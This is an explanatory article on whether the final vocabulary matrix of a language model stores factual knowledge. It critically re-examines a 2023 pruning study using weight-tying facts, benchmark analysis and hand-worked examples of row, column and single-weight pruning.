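# Does the final dense layer of a language model store facts? What pruning and editing experiments show

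## The final dense layer and what it would mean for it to store a fact

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives each token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The standard design is the transformer, a stack of similar processing units that ends in one large matrix. This matrix turns the network's last internal vector into a score for each token. Researchers call it the final dense layer, the language modeling head (LM head), the output embedding or the unembedding. "Vocabulary matrix" is a plainer name, since the matrix has one row for each token.

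A trained model can complete many factual sentences correctly without an outside source, so the facts must be somewhere in its weights, the numbers set by training. People who shrink models want to know where so they can keep the facts, and people who edit models want to know so they can correct wrong ones. In *The Cost of Compression*, Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023) set part of the vocabulary matrix to zero, saw accuracy collapse in some models, and concluded that "the final layers play a crucial role in encoding knowledge". Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the matrix does and what "encoding knowledge" means.

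### From a prompt to a score for every token

Our example is the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", given to a decoder-only model. Such models, which include the GPT and LLaMA families, predict each token from the ones before it. We treat each of the eight words as one token, though a real tokenizer might well split "Eiffel". *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), describes how the model turns these tokens into a prediction.

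The model first replaces each token with a vector from the input embedding, a table with one row of *d* numbers per token. In LLaMA-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, *d* is 4,096 and the table has 32,000 rows. Models also encode word order, either by adding a second vector to the first or within the attention step.

The eight vectors then go up through the transformer blocks. Small models have 12 blocks, LLaMA-7B has 32, and some large models have 96 or more. Each block contains an attention module and a feed-forward network, and each of these computes something to add to the vector at a position, leaving what was there in the sum. The vector at one position after a given block is the hidden state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After *L* blocks it equals

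h_L = e + (a₁ + f₁) + (a₂ + f₂) + … + (a_L + f_L),

where *e* is the token's embedding and *a* and *f* are the additions from the attention module and the feed-forward network of each block.

Attention is the only step that carries information from one position to another. An attention module assigns a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result at the current position. In the example, the model predicts from the last position, where the token is "of", and the embedding of "of" contains nothing about a tower. Attention must therefore bring in whatever makes "Paris" more probable than "Rome", either as information about the tower or as something earlier blocks computed from it.

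The feed-forward network works on each position separately. In its basic form it has two matrices. The first turns the hidden state into a longer list of numbers (2,048 from 512 in the original transformer). A simple function, such as replacing negatives with zero, then acts on each number to give *m₁* to *mₙ*. The second matrix turns this list back into a vector of length *d*. Apart from a constant term, the output is a weighted sum, *m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ*, where each *v* is a fixed vector in the second matrix and each *m* depends on the text. Much of the research on stored facts concerns these *v* vectors, called value vectors.

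After the last block, one further normalisation step rescales the hidden state. Call the result *h*. The vocabulary matrix *W* now produces the logits, the raw scores:

z = W h, or for a single token t, z_t = w_t · h.

Here *w_t* is the row of *W* for token *t*, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing. A row that points in nearly the same direction as *h* gets a high score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If "Paris" scored 18 and "London" 14 (invented numbers), "Paris" would be e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as "London".

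### What "final layer" refers to

Papers on knowledge in language models use "final layer" for at least four things: the vocabulary matrix, the last transformer block, the last several blocks (with no agreed number), and the second matrix inside a feed-forward network at any depth in the model.

Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give an example of the fourth in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*. They report earlier findings that vectors "in the final layer of the MLP" act as basic units of knowledge storage. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the feed-forward network. Every block has one, so LLaMA-7B has 32 such "final layers". In LLaMA models the feed-forward network has three matrices, and Hong and colleagues treat the first two together as the counterpart of the usual first one. In their own experiments they switched off value vectors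 in every block after the fifth, so "final layer" refers to a part of each of those blocks, not to the end of the network.

Namburi and colleagues prune what they call the "final dense layer" or "final layer", but their conclusion is about "the final layers". These terms can refer to the vocabulary matrix or to the last block, which share no weights. By their counts for LLaMA-type models, one block has about 202 million weights, including some 135 million in its feed-forward network, and the vocabulary matrix has 131 million. Damaging the vocabulary matrix leaves the last block's weights unchanged, so evidence about one is not by itself evidence about the other.

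### One matrix at both ends, or two

The input embedding and the vocabulary matrix each have one row of length *d* per token. Many models therefore use a single matrix for both, a practice called weight tying. Press and Wolf (2016) recommended it in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* for the recurrent networks of the time, where it lowered prediction error and saved a good deal of memory.

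BERT, the best-known encoder-only model, ties its weights, so its final dense layer uses the same table as its input embedding. Encoder-only models fill in masked words using the text on both sides of the gap. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of their textbook, give the logits at a masked position as the last hidden state times the transposed input embedding. The code reproduced in the forum thread *Understanding BertLMPredictionHead* uses the same table, but it transforms the hidden state once more before the multiplication and adds a separate constant to each token's score.

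LLaMA-7B has separate matrices for the embedding and the output layer. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which covers a widely used library for running open models, lists weight tying as off in the default LLaMA configuration. Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model (one that maps an input text to an output text), also has two matrices. According to their Hugging Face pages, Flan-T5 has the same improvements as version 1.1 of its parent model T5, and that version stopped sharing weights between the embedding and the output layer.

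The models in the 2023 pruning study differ in this respect and in how much of the network the vocabulary matrix makes up. The counts below are from Namburi and colleagues. Vicuna-7B is LLaMA-7B with further training on conversations, and RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT.

| Model | Vocabulary matrix (million weights) | Total counted (million weights) | Share | Same matrix at the input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
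| BERT-base | 23 | 109 | 21% | yes |
| RoBERTa-base | 39 | 124 | 31% | yes |
| Flan-T5-base | 25 | 223 | 11% | no |
| Vicuna-7B | 131 | 6,607 | 2% | no |

For Flan-T5 and Vicuna the totals leave out the separate input table.

Tying is still common in small models, where it saves the largest share of parameters. Qwen3 models tie their weights up to 4 billion parameters and separate them from 8 billion upwards (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026, *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*). *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 among the models that tie their weights, and DeepSeek-V3-Base and OLMo-2 among those that do not.

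When a model uses the same matrix for input and output, the output role seems to shape it more. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. After fitting the best linear map between the matrices, they measured how closely the vectors for each token lined up, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The tied matrix scored 0.72 against the untied model's output matrix and 0.53 against its input matrix. The two training runs used different versions of the dataset, but a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia showed the same pattern. They propose that the bias arises because the training signal from the output side is much stronger early in training, and the bias shrank when they amplified the signal from the input side. It is therefore reasonable to think of BERT's shared table as mostly a vocabulary matrix, though the input still depends on it.

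### Three senses of "stores a fact"

Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and can state without finding it in the prompt. Researchers usually break it into triples of subject, relation and answer. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of France, capital, Paris, which one can test by having the model fill in the blank after "The capital of France is". The triple behind the earlier Eiffel Tower prompt is Eiffel Tower, city, Paris. The paper cites several studies that found such tests inconsistent or unreliable, and a model that fails on one wording may succeed on another. A wrong answer after a change to the network is therefore weak evidence that the fact is gone.

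Saying that part of a network "stores" such a triple can mean three things. The part may be *needed*, so that the model no longer gives the answer when it is removed. The fact may be *editable* there, so that changing the part's weights changes the answer. Or the part may be *fact-specific*, meaning that it holds the link between this subject and this answer. People ordinarily mean the third when they talk about storing a fact.

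Every document that an office prints depends on its printer. If an investigator smashed the printer and the contracts, invoices and staff list all stopped appearing, they could conclude that the printer was needed for each, but not that it stored them. The documents are on a computer down the corridor, and a second printer could print them all again.

The same printer shows why editing a part doesn't reveal where the original fact was stored. A technician could program the printer to print "Rome" wherever a document has "Paris", which would change the page without changing the file. The printer would then contain the substitution, but the original word would still be in the file. A part can also be fact-specific without being needed. If two computers hold the same file, either one can fail without the file being lost.

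*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether edits work best where a fact appears to be stored. It located facts with causal tracing, which garbles the subject in the prompt and then restores individual hidden states to find which ones bring back the right answer. The tracing results for a block had no statistical correlation with the success of edits to that block's feed-forward weights, and this held across several models, datasets and editing methods. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the fact was stored beforehand.

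Given its position in the network, the vocabulary matrix *W* could plausibly just convert an answer already present in the hidden state *h* into a word. *W* is the same for every prompt and receives only *h*, so if the model answers "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower and "Rome" for the Colosseum, *h* must already differ between the two. The row for "Paris" is also used whenever "Paris" comes next, whether the sentence is about the Louvre, the French government or a fashion show. Press and Wolf described how training forms these rows. At each step, the row of the correct token moves towards the current hidden state by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Every other row moves away from the hidden state in proportion to its own token's probability. The row for "Paris" therefore accumulates traces of all the contexts that preceded the word.

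But the final layer's position alone does not determine whether it stores facts. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no blocks, in which the embedding of the current token goes straight to the vocabulary matrix. Such a model can learn at most how often each token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". This association is in the embedding and vocabulary matrices jointly, because the model has no other weights. Larger models retain this direct path as one term in the sum that produces the logits. The path does not help a model complete the Eiffel Tower sentence, because the current token there is "of", and the path adds the same amount to the score for "Paris" after every "of".

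A more serious possibility is that attention brings information about the tower to the last position, but no block converts it into "Paris". The hidden state would then have one component for the tower and one for "name of a city". Because *W* is linear, each score is the sum of the two components' contributions (apart from a common scaling by the normalisation). If the row for "Paris" partly aligned with both components, "Paris" could score higher than both "Rome" and "Gustave". In that case *W* would hold the link between subject and answer, and would be fact-specific in the full sense. The alternative is that the blocks have already added a vector that points along the row for "Paris", and *W* only turns that vector into a high score. The output is the same in both cases, and destroying *W* would ruin it in both. Distinguishing them requires experiments that examine the hidden state before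 *W* acts on it, or that alter *W* and check whether one fact changes while its neighbours stay the same.

Hong and colleagues' work on value vectors offers one way to test whether damage is specific to particular facts. For each of 525 Wikipedia topics, they wrote ten questions and drew fifty more from unrelated topics. They ranked the value vectors by how much their activation differed between the two sets, switched off the top 10% to 50%, and asked both sets of questions again. Their specialization score is the gap between the two accuracies afterwards, divided by the accuracy before. If a model starts at 80% and falls to 20% on the topic but only to 60% elsewhere, the score is 0.5. If it falls to 20% on everything, the score is zero, because the damage is not specific to the topic. Across 20 models, the score correlated at 0.92 with accuracy on the whole benchmark. The same questions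 were used both to choose the vectors and to measure the damage, which probably inflates the gap. Still, the design compares damage on the topic with damage elsewhere, which a simple removal experiment does not.

### Pruning, sparsity and the two L1 methods

Pruning means setting some of a network's weights to zero, usually to make the network smaller or faster. Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero. The most common method removes the weights that are smallest in magnitude, on the assumption that they matter least.

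L1-unstructured pruning applies this rule to weights one at a time and removes those with the smallest absolute value. L1-structured pruning removes whole rows or whole columns. It adds up the absolute values in each (the L1 norm) and removes those with the smallest sums. A vocabulary matrix for three tokens and a hidden state of three numbers is enough to show the difference:

| Token | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row sum of absolute values |
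|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Rome | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| fish | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Column sum of absolute values | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | |

At one-third sparsity, the unstructured method zeroes −0.1, 0.2 and −0.3, one weight from each row. The structured method zeroes the whole row for "fish" if it works by rows, or all of column 3 if it works by columns. Each option removes three of the nine weights, but losing a row affects only one token, while losing a column affects them all.

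The name "L1-structured" could refer to removing either rows or columns, and users of PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.prune.ln_structured* have to specify which. In the vocabulary matrix of LLaMA-7B, 20% sparsity would mean removing 6,400 of the 32,000 rows or about 819 of the 4,096 columns. Unstructured pruning at the same sparsity would remove about 26 million individual weights scattered over the matrix.

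With weight tying, the final layer and the input embedding share one matrix. If pruning the final layer also zeros weights in the input embedding, a fall in accuracy could come from damage to either one. Whether this happens depends on the code. PyTorch's pruning function keeps the original weights under a new name and gives the pruned module a masked version, so the input embedding may still use the intact weights.

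## The 2023 experiment that pruned the final dense layer

In December 2023, Namburi and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published *The Cost of Compression* in the Findings of EMNLP. They wanted to give people who compress models rules of thumb for how much knowledge the models would lose. Most of the study compares the effects of compressing the attention modules with the effects of compressing the feed-forward networks, using pruning, quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits, here 8 instead of the usual 32), or both.

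The researchers pruned the final dense layer as a separate condition because they took three earlier papers on model editing as evidence that the final layers store much of a model's factual knowledge. However, none of those papers edited the vocabulary matrix.

### Which weights they removed

The study covers thirteen models. The seven encoder-only models are the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, plus DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. The four encoder-decoder models are two sizes of Flan-T5 and two of LaMini-Flan-T5, a version of Flan-T5 trained further on instructions and answers from ChatGPT. The two decoder-only models are Vicuna-7B and WizardLM-7B, both derived from LLaMA.

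Namburi and colleagues list how many weights they counted in the final dense layer of each model. Those counts match the size of the vocabulary matrix, which is the number of tokens in the vocabulary times the length of each row.

| Model | Tokens | Row length | Product (millions) | Final layer as counted (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 30,522 | 768 | 23.4 | 23 |
| BERT-large | 30,522 | 1,024 | 31.3 | 31 |
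| RoBERTa-base | 50,265 | 768 | 38.6 | 39 |
| ALBERT-base | 30,000 | 128 | 3.8 | 4 |
| ALBERT-large | 30,000 | 128 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Flan-T5-large | 32,128 | 1,024 | 32.9 | 33 |
| Vicuna-7B | 32,000 | 4,096 | 131.1 | 131 |

The last transformer block would give quite different numbers, such as about 7 million for BERT-base. ALBERT's counts don't fit the last block either, because they are 4 million for both the base and large versions, even though the large version has wider hidden states and therefore bigger blocks. Both versions use token vectors of length 128, which would explain the equal counts.

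They pruned this matrix at 20% and 40% sparsity. Earlier studies had suggested that models tolerate the loss of 30% to 40% of their weights on ordinary tasks, and the researchers wanted to know whether the same was true of knowledge. At each level they tried both L1-unstructured and L1-structured pruning, but they do not state whether the structured version removed rows or columns. For Vicuna-7B, pruning at 20% sparsity removed 26 million weights, only 0.4% of the model.

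They did not retrain the model after pruning, because they wanted to study the knowledge already in the weights. People who prune models for practical use often retrain them briefly to recover lost accuracy. The experiment therefore measures the immediate damage but doesn't show how much of it brief retraining would undo.

### LAMA, the test for encoder-only models

The experiment tested the encoder-only models on LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a collection of sentences with one word missing. The model scores the tokens that could fill the blank, and its answer counts as correct only if the right word scores highest. In one sentence, the missing word is Florence, the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. The rest of the sentence doesn't reveal the answer, so the model must recall it or guess it from the name. This makes LAMA a fairly direct test of parametric knowledge.

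Three of its four parts cover facts, and the fourth, ConceptNet, covers common sense (for example, "a joke would make you want to *laugh*"). The accuracies below are for intact models.

| Part of LAMA | Questions | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | ALBERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 34,000 | 30.3% | 11.9% | 13.0% |
| Google-RE | 5,500 | 10.3% | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| SQuAD | 305 | 13.0% | 8.4% | 3.9% |
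| ConceptNet | 11,000 | 16.3% | 17.0% | 9.9% |

These scores are low even before pruning, which matters because Namburi and colleagues report losses as a percentage of the starting accuracy. A 50% loss on T-REx would take BERT-base from 30% to 15%, or about 5,000 fewer correct answers. The same loss on Google-RE would mean about 36 fewer correct answers for ALBERT-base. On SQuAD, a single question changes the score by a third of a percentage point. The main result for each model is an average over the four parts. If that average is unweighted, the 305 SQuAD questions count as much as the 34,000 in T-REx.

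### BoolQ, PIQA and Winogrande, the tests for the other models

The experiment evaluated the encoder-decoder and decoder-only models on three different tests from the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for testing language models. Each question has two options, and the harness counts the one to which the model assigns the higher probability as the model's answer.

PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge, such as whether to add water or soda to an ice box to turn it into a cooler. Winogrande tests whether a model can work out what a word refers to. For example, if a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small, "it" must be the suitcase. Namburi and colleagues label both tests as commonsense. Neither covers the kind of facts that LAMA tests, such as birthplaces and capitals.

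BoolQ, which they label "mix", could be a better test of memory, but only if the prompt left out the passage that comes with each question. The dataset consists of yes/no questions that people typed into Google, such as whether there is any dollar bill higher than a 100. A model could answer such a question from memory. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) built the dataset to test reading comprehension, however, and paired every question with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, so a model given the passage did not need to remember the fact.

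The 2023 study very probably used the harness's default BoolQ prompt, which gives the passage, then the question, then the word "Answer:". *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this prompt from a 2024 release of the harness. The 2023 study used a 2021 release and does not print its prompt, but in the notes to their code, Namburi and colleagues describe changing the harness only to make quantization work and mention no change to the tasks.

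Clark and colleagues trained BERT-large on the questions without the passages, and it scored 64.5%, barely above the 62.2% it would have got by always answering "yes". Flan-T5-base, a smaller model, scored 78.9% in the pruning study before any pruning, and it is unlikely to have done that from memory.

When the prompt includes the passage, BoolQ mostly tests drawing conclusions from text. Clark and colleagues sorted a sample of questions by the reasoning they required. In 39% of them, the passage stated or denied the answer in other words, and only 8.5% required outside knowledge to connect the passage with the question. They also found few questions about simple properties of a person or thing, probably because people prefer to ask "When was Obama born?" over "Was Obama born in 1962?" Tropeano and colleagues group BoolQ with tests of inference in part of their analysis.

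None of the three tests measures much factual recall. The experiment properly tested recall in the encoder-only models, but it ran no model on both sets of tests. Any difference in how the model families respond to pruning could therefore come from the models or from the tests.

### How far accuracy fell

Namburi and colleagues describe the final-layer results in words and show them in bar charts without printed values. Their tables give exact accuracies for the quantization experiments but leave out the final-layer results.

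Unstructured pruning harmed encoder-only models less than structured pruning did. For the other two families, accuracy was very close to the majority rate even at 20% sparsity. The majority rate is the score a model would get by always giving the more common correct answer, which in BoolQ is "yes".

The tables list the majority rates and the accuracies of the intact models, so readers can calculate how large a loss this implies.

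| Test | Majority rate | Vicuna-7B, intact | Loss if it falls to the majority rate | Flan-T5-base, intact | Loss if it falls to the majority rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 62.1% | 76.6% | 19% | 78.9% | 21% |
| PIQA | 50.4% | 77.8% | 35% | 66.2% | 24% |
| Winogrande | 50.4% | 67.3% | 25% | 54.2% | 7% |
| Average loss | | | 26% | | 17% |

Judged against the majority rate, a loss of about 26% leaves Vicuna-7B with no measurable ability on these tests. On LAMA, giving the same answer every time would score close to zero, so total failure would be a loss of nearly 100%. The chart of average losses for encoder-only models has a scale that ends at 70%, so even the worst affected seem to have kept roughly 30% of their accuracy. The other model families failed more completely, even though their percentage losses were smaller.

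Flan-T5-base started less than four points above the majority rate on Winogrande, so it had little accuracy to lose there. Its average depends almost entirely on BoolQ and PIQA.

BoolQ scores can also fall because a model starts to favour one answer, which has little to do with knowledge or reading. In another condition, Namburi and colleagues pruned 40% of the attention weights of Flan-T5-large and quantized them. Its BoolQ accuracy dropped from 86% to 41%, far below the 62% for always answering "yes" and close to the 38% for always answering "no". The same model still scored 66% on PIQA, down from 71%. Most likely, the damage tilted it towards "no". Something similar may have happened when they pruned the final layer. *Investigating the Impact of Compression on Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper on the same experiments, charts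 each test separately. Its scale for encoder-decoder models on BoolQ runs to a loss of 60%, about twice what any of them would lose by always answering "yes".

The workshop paper also charts the loss for each part of LAMA, on scales that end at 70% for T-REx and SQuAD and at 80% for Google-RE and ConceptNet. The scales are only a rough guide, but they suggest that in the worst cases pruning hurt common sense (ConceptNet) about as much as factual recall. If the vocabulary matrix held facts in particular, pruning would probably have hurt the factual parts more.

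The paper is also inconsistent about the two pruning methods. In the introduction, Namburi and colleagues write that structured pruning of the final layer did more harm than unstructured pruning across all models. In the results, they make this claim only for encoder-only models. For the other families, they report the fall to the majority rate but don't name the pruning method.

These statements are hard to reconcile. If both methods brought Vicuna-7B down to the majority rate, their results could hardly have differed. If the model did clearly better after unstructured pruning, then removing 20% of the matrix was not enough by itself to cause the collapse, and removing whole rows or columns mattered. In that case, the conclusion about knowledge would depend only on the structured pruning results.

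### The same sparsity in the rest of the network

Accuracy held up better when Namburi and colleagues pruned all the other linear layers instead, meaning the matrices in the attention modules and feed-forward networks. They removed between 10% and 90% of the weights in these layers. Between 10% and 30%, accuracy declined minimally in all three model families. It fell rapidly only above 50%.

In Vicuna-7B, 20% of those layers is about 1.3 billion weights. Removing them did little harm, but removing 26 million weights from the vocabulary matrix, one-fiftieth as many, reportedly left the model close to guessing.

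The tables also omit the exact accuracies for this pruning, but a related condition suggests the size of the effect. When they pruned 20% of Vicuna's attention weights, about 430 million, and also quantized the attention modules, its average accuracy on the three tests fell from 73.9% to 71.2%. Tropeano and colleagues found similar tolerance in Llama-2 7B, whose accuracy on BoolQ fell from 77.7% to 76.5% when they removed eight of its 32 attention modules.

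Weight for weight, the vocabulary matrix appears far more sensitive to pruning than the rest of the network, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The experiment used only unstructured pruning on the other layers, so there are no structured results to compare with those for the vocabulary matrix. It also pruned the other layers "globally", which normally means ranking the weights of all the layers in one list and removing the smallest. Layers with mostly large weights then lose very few, and most of the cuts fall on layers with many small weights. In the final-layer condition, all the cuts had to come from one matrix.

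A better comparison would have been to prune another single part of about the same size, such as the feed-forward network in Vicuna's last block. If removing 20% of that network by the same method had done little harm, that would have shown that the vocabulary matrix was unusual. Pruning that network would also have tested the claim about "the final layers" on a layer that most readers would count among them.

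When Namburi and colleagues quantized all the linear layers, including the vocabulary matrix, the larger LaMini-Flan-T5 model fell from 83.1% to 79.8% on BoolQ and from 70.7% to 67.3% on PIQA. Slightly changing every weight in these layers therefore did only modest damage to this model. Vicuna-7B did much worse, falling to 52.1% on BoolQ, but it fell to 54.4% when they quantized the feed-forward networks alone, so most of that loss probably did not come from the vocabulary matrix. Rounding the matrix's weights seems to do much less damage than setting weights to zero.

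### The two interpretations

Namburi and colleagues interpret the encoder-only results differently from the others, suggesting that the final layer of encoder-only models "might encode knowledge in a structured or modular manner". If so, structured pruning would break up the modules, while unstructured pruning would leave them mostly in place. They add that this hypothesis would fit with editing methods that rely on such structure.

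The difference between the methods is weak evidence for modules, because we would expect it even without them. Unstructured pruning removes the smallest weights in the matrix, whereas structured pruning removes whole rows or columns, which usually include some large weights. Namburi and colleagues note in their background section that aggressive structured pruning can do disproportionate harm. They would have needed to compare the two methods in other layers too to show that the final layer was special in this respect.

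If knowledge were modular, removing one module should also destroy some facts and spare others. An average over thousands of questions cannot show whether this happened. That would require checking which questions each pruned model got wrong, for example with a measure like Hong and colleagues' specialization score, which compares the damage on one topic with the damage elsewhere.

For the decoder-only and encoder-decoder models, the paper infers from the size of the drop in performance that the final layers play a crucial role in encoding knowledge. The results support the claim that the vocabulary matrix is needed for reading a passage, choosing between two household tips and working out what "it" refers to, at least under whichever pruning method caused the collapse. If a model fails at all three tasks at once, the simplest explanation is that it has lost something they all require, such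 as the ability to score words properly.

The experiment's design gives another reason for caution. Vicuna-7B and the Flan-T5 models have separate input tables, so pruning the final layer changes nothing before it. The harness also supplies the full text of each option, so the model never continues from its own mistaken words. For any given item, the last hidden state was therefore the same as in the intact model and still held whatever the blocks had worked out about the question. Pruning damaged only the step that turns this state into scores. The pruned weights might have included some links between subjects and answers, but whether they did can't be determined from accuracy alone.

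The results for the encoder-only models are harder to interpret on this point, because pruning BERT's shared matrix may have damaged the input embeddings as well. The notes to the code describe only the general procedure and do not mention the shared matrix.

A test of general language ability would have helped to separate these possibilities. The usual one is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. Namburi and colleagues reasonably considered it too general to measure knowledge, but that generality would have made it a useful control. If the pruned Vicuna could no longer predict words like "the" and "because", its failure on BoolQ would be poor evidence that it had lost knowledge in particular.

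A compressed model that does worse on factual questions may still contain the facts. In *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2024) test two conjectures about the damage from compression, one of which is that it erases knowledge. Namburi and colleagues' experiment could not settle whether pruning the final layer erases knowledge, because they neither retrained the pruned models nor tried to recover the answers in another way.

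The limitations the researchers state are mostly about compression. They did not measure how much faster the compressed models ran, and they warn that more specialised methods might behave differently and that their findings may not hold for every model. Elsewhere they note that the parts they compressed differ greatly in size and that they did not adjust the results for this. They do not discuss whether a fall in accuracy can show where knowledge is stored, which was reasonable in a study meant to help people choose a compression method. The final-layer result is useful for that purpose, since pruning the vocabulary matrix would make Vicuna-7B only slightly smaller and could ruin it.

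## What zeroing rows, columns or single weights does to the output

Each row of the vocabulary matrix corresponds to a token and each column to a dimension of the hidden state, so zeroing rows, columns or scattered single weights changes a model's output in different ways. A matrix small enough to work through by hand illustrates these differences.

### Five tokens and five dimensions

Suppose a model knows only five tokens and its hidden state has only five numbers. All the values here are invented.

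| Token | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Row sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| London | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Rome | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| the | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| fish | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 2.1 |
| Column sum of absolute values | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | |

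At 20% sparsity, pruning removes five of the 25 weights. Under the L1 rule, row pruning removes the row for "the", column pruning removes column 3, and single-weight pruning removes the five weights of size 0.1, which happen to fall one in each row.

Suppose the Eiffel Tower prompt produces the hidden state (2, 1, −2, 1, 1). The score for "Paris" is then 1.8 + 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 3.8. Working out the others in the same way, before and after pruning, gives:

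| Token | Intact | Row for "the" zeroed | Column 3 zeroed | Five single weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| London | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Rome | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| the | −1.6 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| fish | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

Zeroing the row for "the" leaves the other four scores unchanged and sets the score for "the" to 0 for every prompt (or, in a model like BERT, to the constant the model adds for that token). The model can still predict "the". In this example, its score rises from −1.6 to 0, so its probability rises from 0.3% to 1.6%.

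If another prompt produces the hidden state (−4, 1, −1, 2, 3), the intact scores are all negative: −0.4 for "fish", −0.6 for "the", −1.0 for "London" and −1.7 for both "Paris" and "Rome". The model therefore outputs "fish". Removing the weights for "the" raises its score to 0, so the model outputs "the" instead, with a probability of 42%.

How often this happens in a real model depends on whether its top scores are mostly positive or mostly negative, which has no bearing on what the model knows. Adding the same vector to every row of the matrix would raise or lower every score for a given prompt by the same amount, and softmax would return the same probabilities. Two models could therefore give identical answers to every prompt even if one had mostly positive top scores and the other had mostly negative ones. Zeroing a few rows might ruin the second model while hardly affecting the first.

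In a large vocabulary, zeroed tokens can also take a large share of the probability between them. Zeroing 20% of the rows in LLaMA-7B would give 6,400 tokens a score of 0. If the best token scored 10, it would still rank first, because its softmax weight would be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and each zeroed token's would be e⁰, or 1. But together the 6,400 zeroed tokens would have over a fifth of the probability, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. A test that checks only the top token would miss this, but a person reading text sampled from the model would probably see a stray word every few words.

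Zeroing a column has the same effect on every token's score as setting one entry of the hidden state to zero. In the example, zeroing column 3 changes the answer from "Paris" to "London". The L1 rule selected that column because it had the smallest weights, but the rule does not use the hidden state, whose third entry was as large as any other. That entry added 1.2 to the score for "Paris" and subtracted 0.2 from the score for "London".

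The five single weights do the least damage. The lead of "Paris" over "London" shrinks from 1.1 to 0.8, and the answer survives.

### How much of the matrix each method removes

A short calculation shows that pruning single weights should change the output much less than pruning columns in almost any matrix, not just the one in the example. The calculation assumes that the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, that all columns are about equally large, and that the entries of the hidden state are similar in size and unrelated to the weights. Real models depart from all three assumptions to some degree, so the results are a baseline to compare experiments with.

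We measure the size of a matrix by its squared norm, the sum of the squares of all its weights. Take the standard deviation of the weights as the unit, so that the average squared weight is 1. On a bell curve, the smallest 20% of weights lie within about 0.25 of zero, and their average square is only about 0.02. Removing them therefore removes 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.4%, of the squared norm. In general, the share removed is

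s = p − 2cφ(c),

where *p* is the sparsity, *c* is the cut-off below which weights go, and φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. The square root of *s* gives the typical error in a score relative to the typical size of a score. For 20% sparsity this is about 6.5%.

If all columns are equally large, zeroing 20% of them removes 20% of the squared norm, and the typical error is 45%. Choosing the columns with the smallest sums hardly helps. Each column of LLaMA-7B's matrix has 32,000 weights, and if those were random, the column sums would typically differ from their average by less than half a percent.

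We can also estimate how often a model choosing between two one-word answers would change its choice. If the difference between the two answers' scores follows a bell curve centered on zero, the share of choices that flip is arccos(√(1 − s)) / π.

| What pruning removes | Squared norm removed | Typical error in a score | Two-way choices that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest 20% of single weights | 0.4% | 6.5% | 2% |
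| Smallest 40% of single weights | 3.5% | 19% | 6% |
| 20% of columns | 20% | 45% | 15% |
| 40% of columns | 40% | 63% | 22% |

By this calculation, removing 20% of the columns does more harm than removing 40% of the single weights. If Namburi and colleagues pruned columns, this difference is enough to explain why they saw structured pruning do more harm to encoder-only models. A matrix of random numbers, which contains no modules of knowledge, would show the same difference.

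The calculation also affects the comparison with the rest of the network. The other layers underwent only unstructured pruning, and accuracy fell rapidly above 50% sparsity. Removing 20% of the squared norm by zeroing single weights would require zeroing the smallest 68% of them. Pruning 20% of the vocabulary matrix's columns is therefore roughly as severe, for that matrix, as 68% unstructured pruning, a level at which the other layers also failed. If structured pruning caused the collapse, the vocabulary matrix may be no more fragile than the layers before it.

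If unstructured pruning at 20% flipped 2% of choices at random, Vicuna-7B's score on BoolQ, the yes/no reading test, would slip from 76.6% to about 75.5%. A fall to 62%, the score for always giving the more common answer, would be far more than the baseline predicts and would mean that one of the assumptions was badly wrong.

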